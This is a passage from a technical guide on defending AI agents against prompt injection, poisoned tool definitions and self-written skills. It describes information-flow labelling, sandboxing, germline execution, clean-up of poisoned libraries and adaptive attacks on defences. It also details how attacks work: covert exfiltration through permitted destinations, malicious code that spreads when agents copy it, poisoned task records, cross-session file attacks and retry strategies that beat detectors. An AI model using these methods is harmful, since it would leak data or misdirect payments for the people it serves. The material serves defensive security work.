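4. Before the email tool runs, ordinary code applies two rules. An action with consequences must have a trusted label, and everyone who receives data must be among its permitted readers.
5. The email fails both rules, and the program refuses to send it.

For data z derived from x and y, the combined label is

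readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. Purchasing and finance are the only readers common to both sources, and the untrusted note makes the result untrusted.

FIDES treats system messages and tool descriptions as trusted, so an action caused by a poisoned tool description still has a trusted label and passes the first rule. The second rule can still block the action, because a trusted instruction doesn't add the attacker to the permitted readers. If the emails had carried labels restricting who could read them, this rule would probably have stopped Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor, in which a false claim in a tool description redirected every email.

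*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that documentation signed by a known maintainer might justify more permissive labels. This would be risky for shared definitions, since an attacker with access to the maintainer's account can sign a poisoned definition.

### Keeping agents useful under labels

Labels spread quickly, so after reading a single untrusted note, the agent in the example can't take any consequential action, even a legitimate one. FIDES delays this by storing untrusted text in a variable and giving the main model only the variable's name. If the main model needs information from the text, it queries a second model that has no access to tools. The second model's output can be restricted to yes or no, which leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

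CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the two models more strictly. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the main model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. To email Bob a reminder, for example, the program fetches the last email, has the second model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder. Malicious text in that email can't change the plan, but it could make the second model return a false address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from. Since the address came from an untrusted email, the program sends the reminder only if the address is already on a trusted list or the user approves it.

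Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks had succeeded against a plain agent, and none succeeded once the program enforced the rules. The cost was that agents completed fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking them. With GPT-4o, the completion rates were:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
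|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, without rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%, so current models would probably lose less. Better models won't eliminate the loss, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. The purchasing agents have a similar problem, since every payment starts with an outsider's invoice. The company could let the payment tool take the amount from the invoice but require the bank account number to come from the supplier register.

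Several newer systems try to make labels less restrictive. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected a tool call and drops the labels of the others. In a test with rules like those of FIDES, it let none of 34 attack calls through. Its protection depends on the estimate being right, so it gives a weaker guarantee than keeping every label. *APPA* (2026) marks results from unlabelled tools as unknown and lets them pass through intermediate steps without blocking the agent too early.

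### When a tool remembers earlier calls

FIDES and CaMeL label a tool's reply mainly by which tool produced it and what data the tool received in that call. This works if the reply depends only on the current call. A tool that keeps data from an earlier call can return it later with the wrong label.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues demonstrated this with CaMeL's published code in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (November 2026). They gave a tool a private email in one call. In a later call, the tool returned the email's text, and CaMeL labelled the reply as public. CaMeL's rules then allowed the agent to send the text to an untrusted recipient, although they blocked an attempt to send the same email directly. The leak was possible only if the company had declared that the tool had no side effects, and CaMeL accepts such a declaration without checking it. The researchers had no FIDES code to test, so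 they relied on its published description.

The second rule in the price example therefore protects the agreements only while they keep their label. If the invoice reader receives and stores an agreement, a later reply could contain the prices under an invoice's label.

### A signed tool that leaked through a sandbox

A sandbox limits the tool's own program, however its data is labeled. The operating system lets the program open only certain files and connect only to certain addresses. Unlike the sandbox used in screening, this one stays in place as long as the tool is in use.

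An agent can leak data even if it can only send to permitted addresses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injected prompt that makes an agent with permission to send email hide secrets in a plausible message. Aun and colleagues showed that a tool's code can leak data in the same way, even when the model works correctly.

The researchers tested MCPGuard-Dynamic, a sandbox for MCP tools that they consider state of the art and that Meta released in May 2026. Its strongest settings add checks to the core of the operating system. The researchers wrote a tool that reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The tool did its advertised job and had a valid signature, which proves only who published it.

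In a session of six calls, the agents' tools summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to the outside service, and posted a press release. The scanning tool secretly kept data from the personnel and board documents and added it to the invoice request. The service was allowed to receive the invoice but not the other documents. The data reached the service in all three trials under each of the sandbox's seven configurations. A cruder version of the tool, which tried to connect to an unlisted address, failed in every trial under the four configurations with operating-system checks.

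The researchers then had a language model write additional malicious versions of a note-reading tool, and kept 91 that leaked data when nothing blocked them. A list of permitted destinations, enforced the way such sandboxes enforce it, stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted destination. Because the researchers chose the mix of the two kinds, the overall rate of 78% doesn't show how often such a list would stop real attacks.

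The list worked as designed, because it controls where a tool connects, not what it sends. An attacker who sends data to a permitted destination also has to retrieve it, for example by running the service there or reading a page where the data appears. The publisher of a malicious tool may well run the service the tool relies on. The purchasing company has to let its invoice reader contact the maker's server, so a destination list can't protect the data from a dishonest maker.

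### A disposable copy for each call

Aun and colleagues' remedy, germline execution, controls what data the tool has when it sends something. The computer first starts a process that loads the tool's code but never receives user data. For each call, the computer makes one or more copies of this process, gives each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to see, and deletes the copies when the call ends.

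The company gives every item a label and every destination a clearance, both in the form of sets. Item x may go to destination d only if

label(x) ⊆ clearance(d)

This means that the clearance has to include every category in the label. Suppose a call involves an invoice labelled "finance" and a salary sheet labelled "personnel". The outside scanning service has clearance for finance only, while the agent may see both. The call then proceeds as follows:

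1. A program called the broker sees that the service and the agent may receive different data, so it plans two copies.
2. The first copy gets the invoice and the salary sheet's name, but not the sheet's contents. The broker delivers this copy's request to the service and records the reply.
3. The second copy gets both documents. If it makes the same request, the broker gives it the recorded reply without contacting the service again.
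4. If the second copy's request differs, perhaps because hidden code has added salaries to it, the broker holds it back and records the difference as possible evidence against the tool.
5. The second copy returns its result to the agent, with a label covering everything it received.

The hidden code still runs, but the only copy that can reach the service has no salaries to send. The next call starts from the clean process, so the tool can't carry anything over in its memory. A tool with a legitimate need to keep data between calls can store it through the broker, which keeps separate storage for each clearance.

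The researchers compared this method with alternatives they built themselves, using 51 attack cases with three trials each. They planted random markers in the protected data and counted a leak when a marker reached a destination not cleared to receive it.

| Protection | Runs with a leak, of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on each reply | 108 (70.6%) |
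| The same, with a sandbox | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for each call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One disposable copy for each call, holding all its data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Separate copies for destinations with different clearances | 0 |

After the sandbox, starting a new process for each call produced the largest drop, because it removes most of what a tool could retain between calls. A tool could still mix two documents within one call, so the separate copies were needed too. The result of zero applies to attacks the researchers designed and markers their detector could recognise. With all these protections in place, the tools still completed every harmless step in the test.

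The delay is small for an agent. A call with one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. Each further copy added about 56 milliseconds, but most calls in the researchers' harmless workload needed only one copy. When a language model ran whole tasks, the median task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds with the alternatives.

Aun and colleagues also prove that a destination can't receive the contents of data it has no clearance for, however a tool encodes them. The proof rests on several assumptions:

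- The operating system, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels are all correct.
- The clean process really contains no user data, and each copy can communicate only through the broker.
- Function names, arguments, and the names and labels of items are public. A secret in a file name could therefore leak.
- A destination may remember anything it was allowed to see, so its replies get the most restrictive label that its clearance permits.
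- The tool doesn't send information through the timing of its requests, which the proof leaves out.

The method also can't copy a tool that runs on its publisher's computers. For these tools, the broker relies on the restrictive reply labels, which can interfere with ordinary work. In one test with a harmless remote tool, the restrictive labels blocked all three attempts to publish something, while ordinary labels blocked one.

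### Human approval for acts that nobody can undo

Deleting a draft from a system with backups does little harm, but money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover. A person should approve bank transfers and other actions that may be irreversible before they happen. The payment program should determine when a transfer needs approval, because a poisoned definition could lead the model to treat approval as unnecessary.

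If the program asks too often, people will approve requests without reading them. Willison quotes CaMeL's designers, who list this approval fatigue among the system's limits, along with the work of writing and maintaining its rules. The purchasing company should therefore require approval only for a few important events, such as the first payment to a supplier or a change to a supplier's bank account.

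The approval screen should show the signed contract, or state that there isn't one, because "approved supplier: yes" would only repeat the poisoned entry.

### Paying a falsely approved supplier

None of the technical limits would stop the approved-supplier attack. The agents use only the data, tools and bank connection that every legitimate payment needs, and no confidential data goes to anyone who isn't allowed to see it. Labels wouldn't help either, because the glossary counts as a trusted source. Aun and colleagues say their method doesn't cover harmful requests that carry no protected data, such as a command to delete something.

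A spending cap can still limit the loss. Suppose the attacker has one firm with a pending application and sends 40 invoices a day for 5,000 euros each, and the company discovers the altered entry after five working days. Without any limit, it will have paid

40 × 5,000 × 5 = 1,000,000 euros

A daily cap of 10,000 euros for each agent wouldn't reduce this loss, because the fifty agents could together pay 500,000 euros a day and the attacker asks for only 200,000. The payment program has to add up payments across all the agents. If it allows a combined 20,000 euros a day to suppliers that the company first paid within the last 30 days, the loss over five days is at most 100,000 euros.

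A second sign-off can reduce the expected loss further, depending on what triggers it. If only payments above 2,000 euros need one, an attacker who knows this can send ten invoices a day for exactly 2,000 euros and still take the full 100,000. Requiring a sign-off for the first payment to each new supplier closes this gap. If the reviewer compares the supplier with the contract files and catches a false approval with probability q, the expected loss is at most

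(1 − q) × daily cap × days until discovery

With q = 0.9, this comes to 0.1 × 20,000 × 5 = 10,000 euros. Actual losses vary widely around this average, because the company loses nothing nine times out of ten and up to 100,000 euros the tenth time.

| Limits | Loss after five days |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 euros |
| 10,000 euros a day for each agent | 1,000,000 euros |
| 20,000 euros a day for all new suppliers together | Up to 100,000 euros |
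| The same cap, and a reviewer who checks the contract before the first payment | Up to 10,000 euros on average |
| The same cap, and a reviewer who checks only the glossary | Up to 100,000 euros |

The attacker could also apply with ten firms. If the reviewer judges each one independently and the company keeps paying new suppliers after each rejection, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The company should stop all payments to new suppliers after the first rejection for a missing contract, until someone finds out why the agents treated that supplier as approved. The extra firms then don't help the attacker, because if the reviewer rejects the first one, the others don't get paid.

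Under these limits, honest new suppliers may have to wait for their money when the cap is full, and somebody has to check every first payment. The cap also depends on someone finding the altered entry soon, because after 30 days the attacker's firm no longer counts as new.

A wrong conclusion is harder to limit than a payment. If the purchasing agents also produce a monthly list of approved suppliers, the attacker's firm will appear on it, and other departments may order from the firm. The agents are supposed to write this list, so a program has no forbidden action to block and no amount to cap.

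## Controlling definitions that agents write and removing poisoned ones

If other agents read the purchasing agents' monthly list of approved suppliers, the list becomes a shared specification. No scanner or reviewer has checked it, because no outsider submitted it. Some systems let agents add to the library by design. After finishing a task, an agent saves what it learned as a new skill, which other agents load for later tasks.

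Some agents write these skills by reading code already in the library and producing something similar, and others by turning records of successful tasks into general advice. An attacker can influence both kinds of source material, and the resulting skill has a new name, wording and hash. Controls on outside submissions miss the new skill because the scan and the publisher's signature cover only the original entry.

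### Skills copied from poisoned code

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) tested the first route on coding agents that write their own tools. The study calls these tools "skills", meaning pieces of executable code, not folders with a SKILL.md file. The researchers added eight poisoned tools to a library of 232 harmless ones. Each poisoned tool did a useful job, such as running tests, but also collected secret keys and sent them to a server. Comments and structure around the harmful code made it look like a required part of every tool.

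The agents worked on 153 tasks taken from real bug reports. For each task, a program found the five tools in the library whose descriptions best matched it and showed the agent their code. The agent then solved the task and saved a new tool. The agent could not call the poisoned tools, so it could spread the harmful code only by copying it. The keys were fake, and the server was on the test machine.

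All six models copied the harmful code, in 20.3 to 41.8% of tasks. This added 31 to 64 malicious tools to the eight the attacker had planted, so the libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many as the attacker had put in. Nearly all the copies worked; with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 62 of 64 contacted the server.

The rate is the product of two probabilities:

share of tasks with a new malicious tool = P(a poisoned tool is among the five) × P(the agent copies it, if it is)

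The first rate was 78.4% for every model because the search doesn't depend on the model. The second ranged from 25.9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Multiplying the two rates gives the 20.3% and 41.8%.

The test conditions favoured the attack, because the agents had to write a tool for every task and the researchers had picked tasks for which such tools are useful. Over all 500 tasks in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 25.8%. But an attacker who knows what kind of work the agents do can raise the rate. When the researchers rewrote only the descriptions of the poisoned tools to suit one type of task, the rate reached 86.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next on 15 testing tasks. Even without the misleading comments, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks.

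### What happens after the planted tools are gone

In a second experiment, the researchers deleted the eight planted tools after the first round and let the agents continue for five more rounds. In each round, new agent-written tools replaced half of the library.

| Model | Growth per round, predicted | Growth per round, observed | Infection rate after five rounds, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
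| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 | 197% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.04 | 119% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.98 | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 | 50% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general tools that matched many tasks, and the share of its tasks that produced a malicious tool rose to 68%, even though the attacker's own tools were long gone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied most readily in the first test, but its infection died out. Its tools were so specialised that the search never returned an infected one in 765 later tasks.

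The predictions come from a formula like those used for epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that an agent copies an infected tool it sees, q is the number of tasks per round in which the search returns that tool, and φ is the share of new tools that enter the library. The infection should grow if ρ is above 1. The formula predicted growth for all six models, but the infection grew in only two, mainly because infected tools compete with other entries for the same five places. The formula is therefore a poor forecast, but defenders can still use it to decide where to act, because lowering any of the three factors far enough stops the spread.

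### Defences against copying

Wu and colleagues ran four existing detectors on the planted tools and on the agents' copies:

| Detector | Planted tools flagged, of 8 | Agents' copies flagged | Clean agent-written tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the planted tools' names | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit, a code scanner | 8 | 85% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt Guard, an injection detector | 8 | 11% | 43% |

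Bandit's apparently useful results depended on a single line. After the researchers changed that line, Bandit flagged only two of the eight planted tools and 7% of the copies. Prompt Guard also flagged 47% of the harmless library.

A filter that rejected new tools matching the known harmful pattern kept all the copies out of the library. But the agents had run their tools before the filter checked them, and the fake keys leaked in 49 of the 153 tasks. Checking tools when they are stored protects other agents and later tasks, but the agent that writes the tool still needs a sandbox.

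The researchers' own remedy, a short addition to the system prompt, lowers c. It told agents that such required-looking code might be a sign of tampering and that they should copy only what the task needs. The rate of new malicious tools fell to 1.8% or less for every model on two benchmarks, with no significant loss in completed tasks. The rate was at most 1.3% for five rewritten versions of the attack. A general warning to be careful hardly helped, leaving DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 30%, so the good results depend on describing this particular trick.

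The other remedy brings q close to zero by splitting the library into two levels. Agents can search only the first level, which holds entries that a human curator has signed, and everything they write goes to the second. The researchers prove that an infected copy then has a negligible chance of reaching another task, whichever model the agents use. The proof assumes that agents have no way to obtain a signature, that text from the second level doesn't leak back through memory summaries or error messages, and that nobody moves an entry up to the first level. If a curator moves one up after a review, the protection is only as good as the review. The remedy also doesn't keep out a poisoned tool that the curator signed originally.

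### Skills learned from successful work

The second route needs no harmful code. *SKILLPOISON* (Zhang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that uses only records of tasks the agent really solved. It relies on a habit that works in some situations and fails in others. For example, some tasks require renumbering a table's rows after filtering it, while others need the original row numbers.

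The attacker chooses up to 15 successful runs, from different kinds of task, in which the habit helped. A language model adds a note to each, explaining how the habit led to success. The attacker can't change the runs, their results or the finished skill. The agent's own learning program then reads the records and writes a skill that recommends the habit in general, without stating the conditions under which it worked.

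Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on two learning programs, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and write data-analysis code. They counted an attack as successful when the agent failed a task it had solved without the attack and its answer showed signs of the habit.

| Learning program and model | Inference | Same meaning | Code |
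|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.7% | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| AutoSkill, Qwen V3.8 Flash | 84.0% | 64.1% | 51.2% |
| AutoSkill, GPT-5.5 | 34.0% | 52.3% | 40.3% |
| Trace2Skill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.1% | 95.7% | 36.6% |
| Trace2Skill, Qwen V3.8 Flash | 78.0% | 24.1% | 11.9% |
| Trace2Skill, GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 17.2% | 23.8% |

The 95.7% in the abstract is the highest of 18 results, and the lowest is 11.9%. The results depended heavily on the number of records. In the setting that produced 95.7%, five records gave 23.5% and ten gave 73.5%.

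The only defences in these tests were the learning programs' own checks, which worked against cruder attacks. When the researchers tried two older methods that put the harmful behaviour openly into the records, the programs rejected 24 of 36 attempts, and only three attempts produced the complete behaviour. The new attack passed the checks because the runs contained nothing false.

Somebody had to choose the records and write the notes for this attack, so it doesn't show that any agent learning from ordinary work will poison itself this way. On the inference task with AutoSkill and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack lowered accuracy from 94% to 24%. Accuracy rose to 96% when the researchers left out the notes, and also when they kept the notes but stopped arranging the records across kinds of task. For code, leaving out either made little difference. A maintainer can therefore let a fixed rule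 choose the records, include some failures, and discard explanations that come from outside. These steps take little effort, but the study didn't test them.

The same mistake could happen in purchasing without an attacker. Suppose that on 15 occasions staff told an agent to pay a supplier whose approval was pending, because the signed contract had arrived that morning and nobody had updated the database. All 15 payments were right. If the agent sums them up as "suppliers with pending approval can be paid", it has written the same rule as the attacker.

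### Files that carry an attack into the next session

Agents also leave text for each other in ordinary working files. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks in which the attacker controls two skills that an agent uses in separate sessions. The agent loses its conversation history between the sessions but keeps its files.

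In one of their examples, the first skill summarises customer support records and makes the agent add a note to the summary file to send a copy to a second address. Nothing has leaked yet. In the next session, the user asks the agent to submit the summary, and the second skill contains an instruction to complete any pending actions in the file. The agent sends the summary to the right place and a copy to the attacker.

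The October study has 270 such cases from 30 pairs of business tasks. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each ran every case once, in their developers' own agent programs. The attacker reached the goal in 64.7% of runs, ranging from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 50.2% of runs, the attack worked through the saved file, as planned. In 53.0% of runs, the agent completed both the user's tasks and the attacker's goal, so a user who checked only the requested work would not have noticed the attack.

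A third of the cases carried false facts instead of orders or misplaced data. In one, the first skill recorded a software fault as resolved because a workaround existed, and the second then told customers that the fault was fixed. These cases succeeded through the saved file most often, in 61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5% for orders and 40.0% for misplaced data. They also most closely resemble the approved-supplier edit.

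The proposed defence, SkillRelayGuard, works in three steps:

1. At the end of a session, a separate model works out which skill influenced which file. It must cite the skill's text, the agent's action and the change in the file. The program stores this record where the agent can't alter it.
2. When an agent later opens the file, the program shows it the record, with a reminder that nothing in the file can extend what the user has authorised.
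3. Before the agent sends or submits something, another model compares the request with the user's task and the original documents, and gives advice. The agent makes the decision.

Liao and colleagues tested it in three agent settings:

| | Without SkillRelayGuard | With SkillRelayGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reached the goal | 69.5% | 10.9% |
| Attack worked through the saved file | 54.8% | 10.0% |
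| Agent completed the user's tasks | 79.6% | 87.5% |

The defence used 4.3% of all tokens, a small share for such a large effect. The result calls for caution because GPT-5.4 both gave the advice during the runs and judged afterwards whether the attacks had succeeded. If it overlooks a certain kind of violation, it would do so both times, and the run would count as safe. The review also needs an original document that contradicts the file. In the purchasing company, that document might be the glossary.

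### Rules for entries that agents write

The purchasing company can let its agents write skills if it treats each one as a submission from a stranger. Four rules cover most of the risk:

- *Quarantine.* A new entry goes to a store that other agents can't search. If the agent that wrote it needs it again for the same task, it runs in a sandbox.
- *A record of sources.* The agent's program, not the model, notes every definition, file and task record that was in the context window when the agent wrote the entry, with the hash of each. The list will be too long, because nobody can tell which of these the model actually used. But it makes a later search possible.
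- *No automatic promotion.* An entry enters the shared library only after the term's owner has reviewed it, the conformance cases have passed and a person has signed it. Frequent use or a good success rate doesn't count as a review, since every record in the SkillPoison attack was a success.
- *An expiry date.* The program deletes a quarantined entry after, say, 30 days. A promoted entry lapses no later than the earliest of its sources, so that somebody looks at it again when the definition behind it comes up for review.

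Expiry helps only when combined with quarantine. In the EVOMAL experiments, replacing more of the library each round made infection worse when agents wrote the new tools. With the planted tools still in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection rate didn't grow when a quarter of the library was replaced per round, but it reached 60.1% and was still rising when three quarters were replaced.

The third rule takes the most work. If fifty agents each write one skill each working day, reviewers receive 250 a week, which takes 125 hours at half an hour each. The company should let most of them expire and review only those that somebody asks for. It will lose some useful skills this way, and agents will solve the same problem more than once.

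### The order of removal

Deleting a poisoned entry is only the beginning, because agents may have copied it, remembered it or acted on it. The steps should come in this order:

1. *Revoke it.* Put the entry's hash on a list that every agent's program checks before loading anything, and block the account that made the change. Keep a copy as evidence.
2. *Find every reader and every derived entry.* The lookup logs show which agents loaded that hash. The source records show which entries agents wrote after reading it. Revoke those too and repeat the search for each of them, until it finds nothing new. Searching for the poisoned text isn't enough, because agents reword what they copy.
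3. *Clear memories and caches.* End the running sessions, since the text is still in their context windows. Then delete stored copies, and check the agents' memory files. ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, a security vendor's page, warns that instructions a skill has written into such a file may survive indefinitely after the skill is gone.
4. *Rerun the affected decisions.* Apply the correct definition in a test copy and compare the results with what the agents did. People deal with whatever can't be undone.
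5. *Restore a known good version.* This comes last because an agent with a poisoned memory could otherwise write the false rule straight back into a clean library.

A registry can do only part of the first step for its users. Registries removed 147 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had reported, which stopped new installations, but copies already installed stay on users' computers until the users delete them. The same is true of cloned Paperclip skills that were installed before their removal. A company needs its own inventory of installed skills, with hashes, to know whether a removal affects it.

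### Removing the approved-supplier edit

Suppose an attacker uses a purchasing manager's account to approve the altered entry, and someone in finance notices it five working days later. The company logs lookups and sources but hasn't introduced quarantine yet. The maintainer revokes the altered text (hash c41a), blocks the manager's account and holds all payments, since most invoices can wait a day.

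The log shows that all fifty agents loaded the altered entry, 25,000 times in total. A search of the source records for entries based on it finds a skill called "urgent invoices", which one agent wrote on the second day. Its instruction is to pay at once if the supplier has a pending application. The skill doesn't contain the words "approved supplier", so a text search for the term would have missed it. A second search, for entries based on the skill, finds the monthly supplier list, which another agent compiled. A third search, for entries based on the list, finds nothing. The maintainer revokes the skill and the list.

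Next, the maintainer ends all fifty sessions, deletes the cached copies of the three entries and rebuilds the search index. The maintainer then restores each agent's memory from the backup made the night before the edit. This erases a week of notes, which matters little for invoices, and is safer than having someone search fifty files for one bad sentence. The maintainer also checks the purchasing wiki, because the nightly copy could bring the altered wording back.

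A program then applies the approved rule to all 25,000 lookups. It uses the supplier records as they stood at the time of each lookup, since the attacker may have changed them afterwards. The answer stays the same for 24,800 lookups. The other 200 are for the attacker's 5,000-euro invoices. The daily cap for new suppliers limited the payment program to paying 20 of these, or 100,000 euros. The maintainer cancels the 180 still waiting, and finance calls the bank about the 20 that were paid. Somebody also has to phone every department that received the supplier list, because orders placed with the attacker's firm don't appear in the purchasing agents' log.

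Before payments resume, each of the fifty agents runs the 16 conformance cases against the approved text (hash 3b9e). Testing one agent would show that the text is right, but not that the other 49 have clean memories. This takes less than three minutes, because each case takes ten seconds and all the agents work at once. Two managers whose accounts the attacker didn't use then sign the old text under a new version number, and an agent compiles a new supplier list from it. The "urgent invoices" skill stays deleted.

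Without the source records, the maintainer would have had to examine every entry the agents had written since the edit. At one skill per agent per day, that is 250 entries instead of two.

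## Testing the defences against an attacker who adapts

After the clean-up, the attacker still wants the money and now knows which edit the company noticed, so the next one will look different. An *adaptive attacker* knows how a defence works and changes the attack until it gets through. Most published scores for scanners and models don't account for adaptive attackers, because the researchers ran a fixed set of attacks and counted the successes.

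A defence's score against a fixed set of attacks usually overstates the protection it gives. The developer may have tuned the defence on similar attacks, and a real attacker can try again after a failure or choose another route. If a scanner catches 98% of malicious skills but 300 employees can edit the purchasing wiki, an attacker on the staff will edit the wiki rather than submit a skill.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

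In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how large the error can be. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

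For each defence, the researchers picked the methods most likely to break it. In one method, a language model rewrote failed attacks using feedback from the defended system. In another, they trained an attacker model on its own successful attacks. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model, let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but over 95% of attacks that could adapt. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, the share let through rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also got past three injection detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time, and combining detectors didn't solve the problem.

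The attacker could revise the text many times in each case, so these rates are not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The detectors may still be worth having, since they block people who try something simple once. But a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of how well the detectors would stop someone who keeps trying.

The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried 40 challenges. Together, the participants beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of them.

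The contest shows that a defence can greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed and still fail. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and treats tool calls that appear in both runs as a sign of injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, it cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still got 69 injections past MELON across all the models.

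Data Sentinel checks whether a text has pulled a model away from its task. The attack that beat it redefined the terms of the task, much like the approved-supplier edit. The researchers say such changes could be very hard to detect.

### Contests and tests in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, which Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

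The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Those attacks worked against each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time, so an attacker can prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

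Participants in the contest saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An insider at the purchasing company might know that much, but outsiders rarely do, so their success rates would probably be lower. The harmful actions in the contest were also clearly against the user's wishes, whereas a false definition makes a wrong payment look right, so the contest is weak evidence about false definitions.

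The 13 models date from 2025, and some newer ones resist injection better. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026 and then started a public bug bounty on complete agent programs.

Controls outside the model have done better against adaptive attackers, though on less evidence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check suits a company that knows exactly which text must not get out, but it would not catch a wrong payment, which contains no such text.

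*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. When the researchers aimed a new attack at the language model that updates this list, the success rate was 2.6%.

The researchers point out that the attack may have been weak because its new wording was less persuasive to the agent. They tried only one attack of this kind, on a small open model, and they work for a company that builds similar tools. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

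### Retries, layers and clean results

The formula for conformance cases also works in the attacker's favour. If each of n independent attempts gets through with probability p, at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that passes 5% of the time therefore has a 95% chance of passing at least once in 59 attempts, since 1 − 0.95^59 is about 0.95. Better defences raise the number, but not beyond the reach of a program that submits all day:

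| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are probably lower because some targets resist nearly every attack while others fail early. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it ignores what an attacker learns from each failure.

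Layers have a similar problem. Suppose an entry must pass three checks, each of which misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three checks miss the same attacks, 20% of attacks get through, and the second and third checks add nothing. An attacker who can keep trying needs 373 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one attack through if the checks miss attacks independently, but only 14 if they all miss the same ones.

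The real figure usually lies in between. Suppose none of the three checks can detect one attack in ten, and they fail independently on the rest. If each still misses 20% overall, about 10% of attacks get past all three. But an attacker who discovers the undetectable kind will use only that kind and get through every time. A character check, a set of static rules and a malware lookup would all miss the approved-supplier edit. A fourth scanner of the same sort wouldn't help, but a purchasing manager who compares the old and new wording might catch it.

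A test without any failures also leaves room for doubt. The highest true rate that would still produce no failures in n independent runs 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the 153 runs in which the disposable copies leaked nothing, this gives a limit of about 1.9%. At a true rate of 1.9%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The 153 runs consisted of three trials of each of 51 attacks. If all three trials of an attack were bound to have the same result, there were only 51 independent results, and the limit rises to 5.7%.

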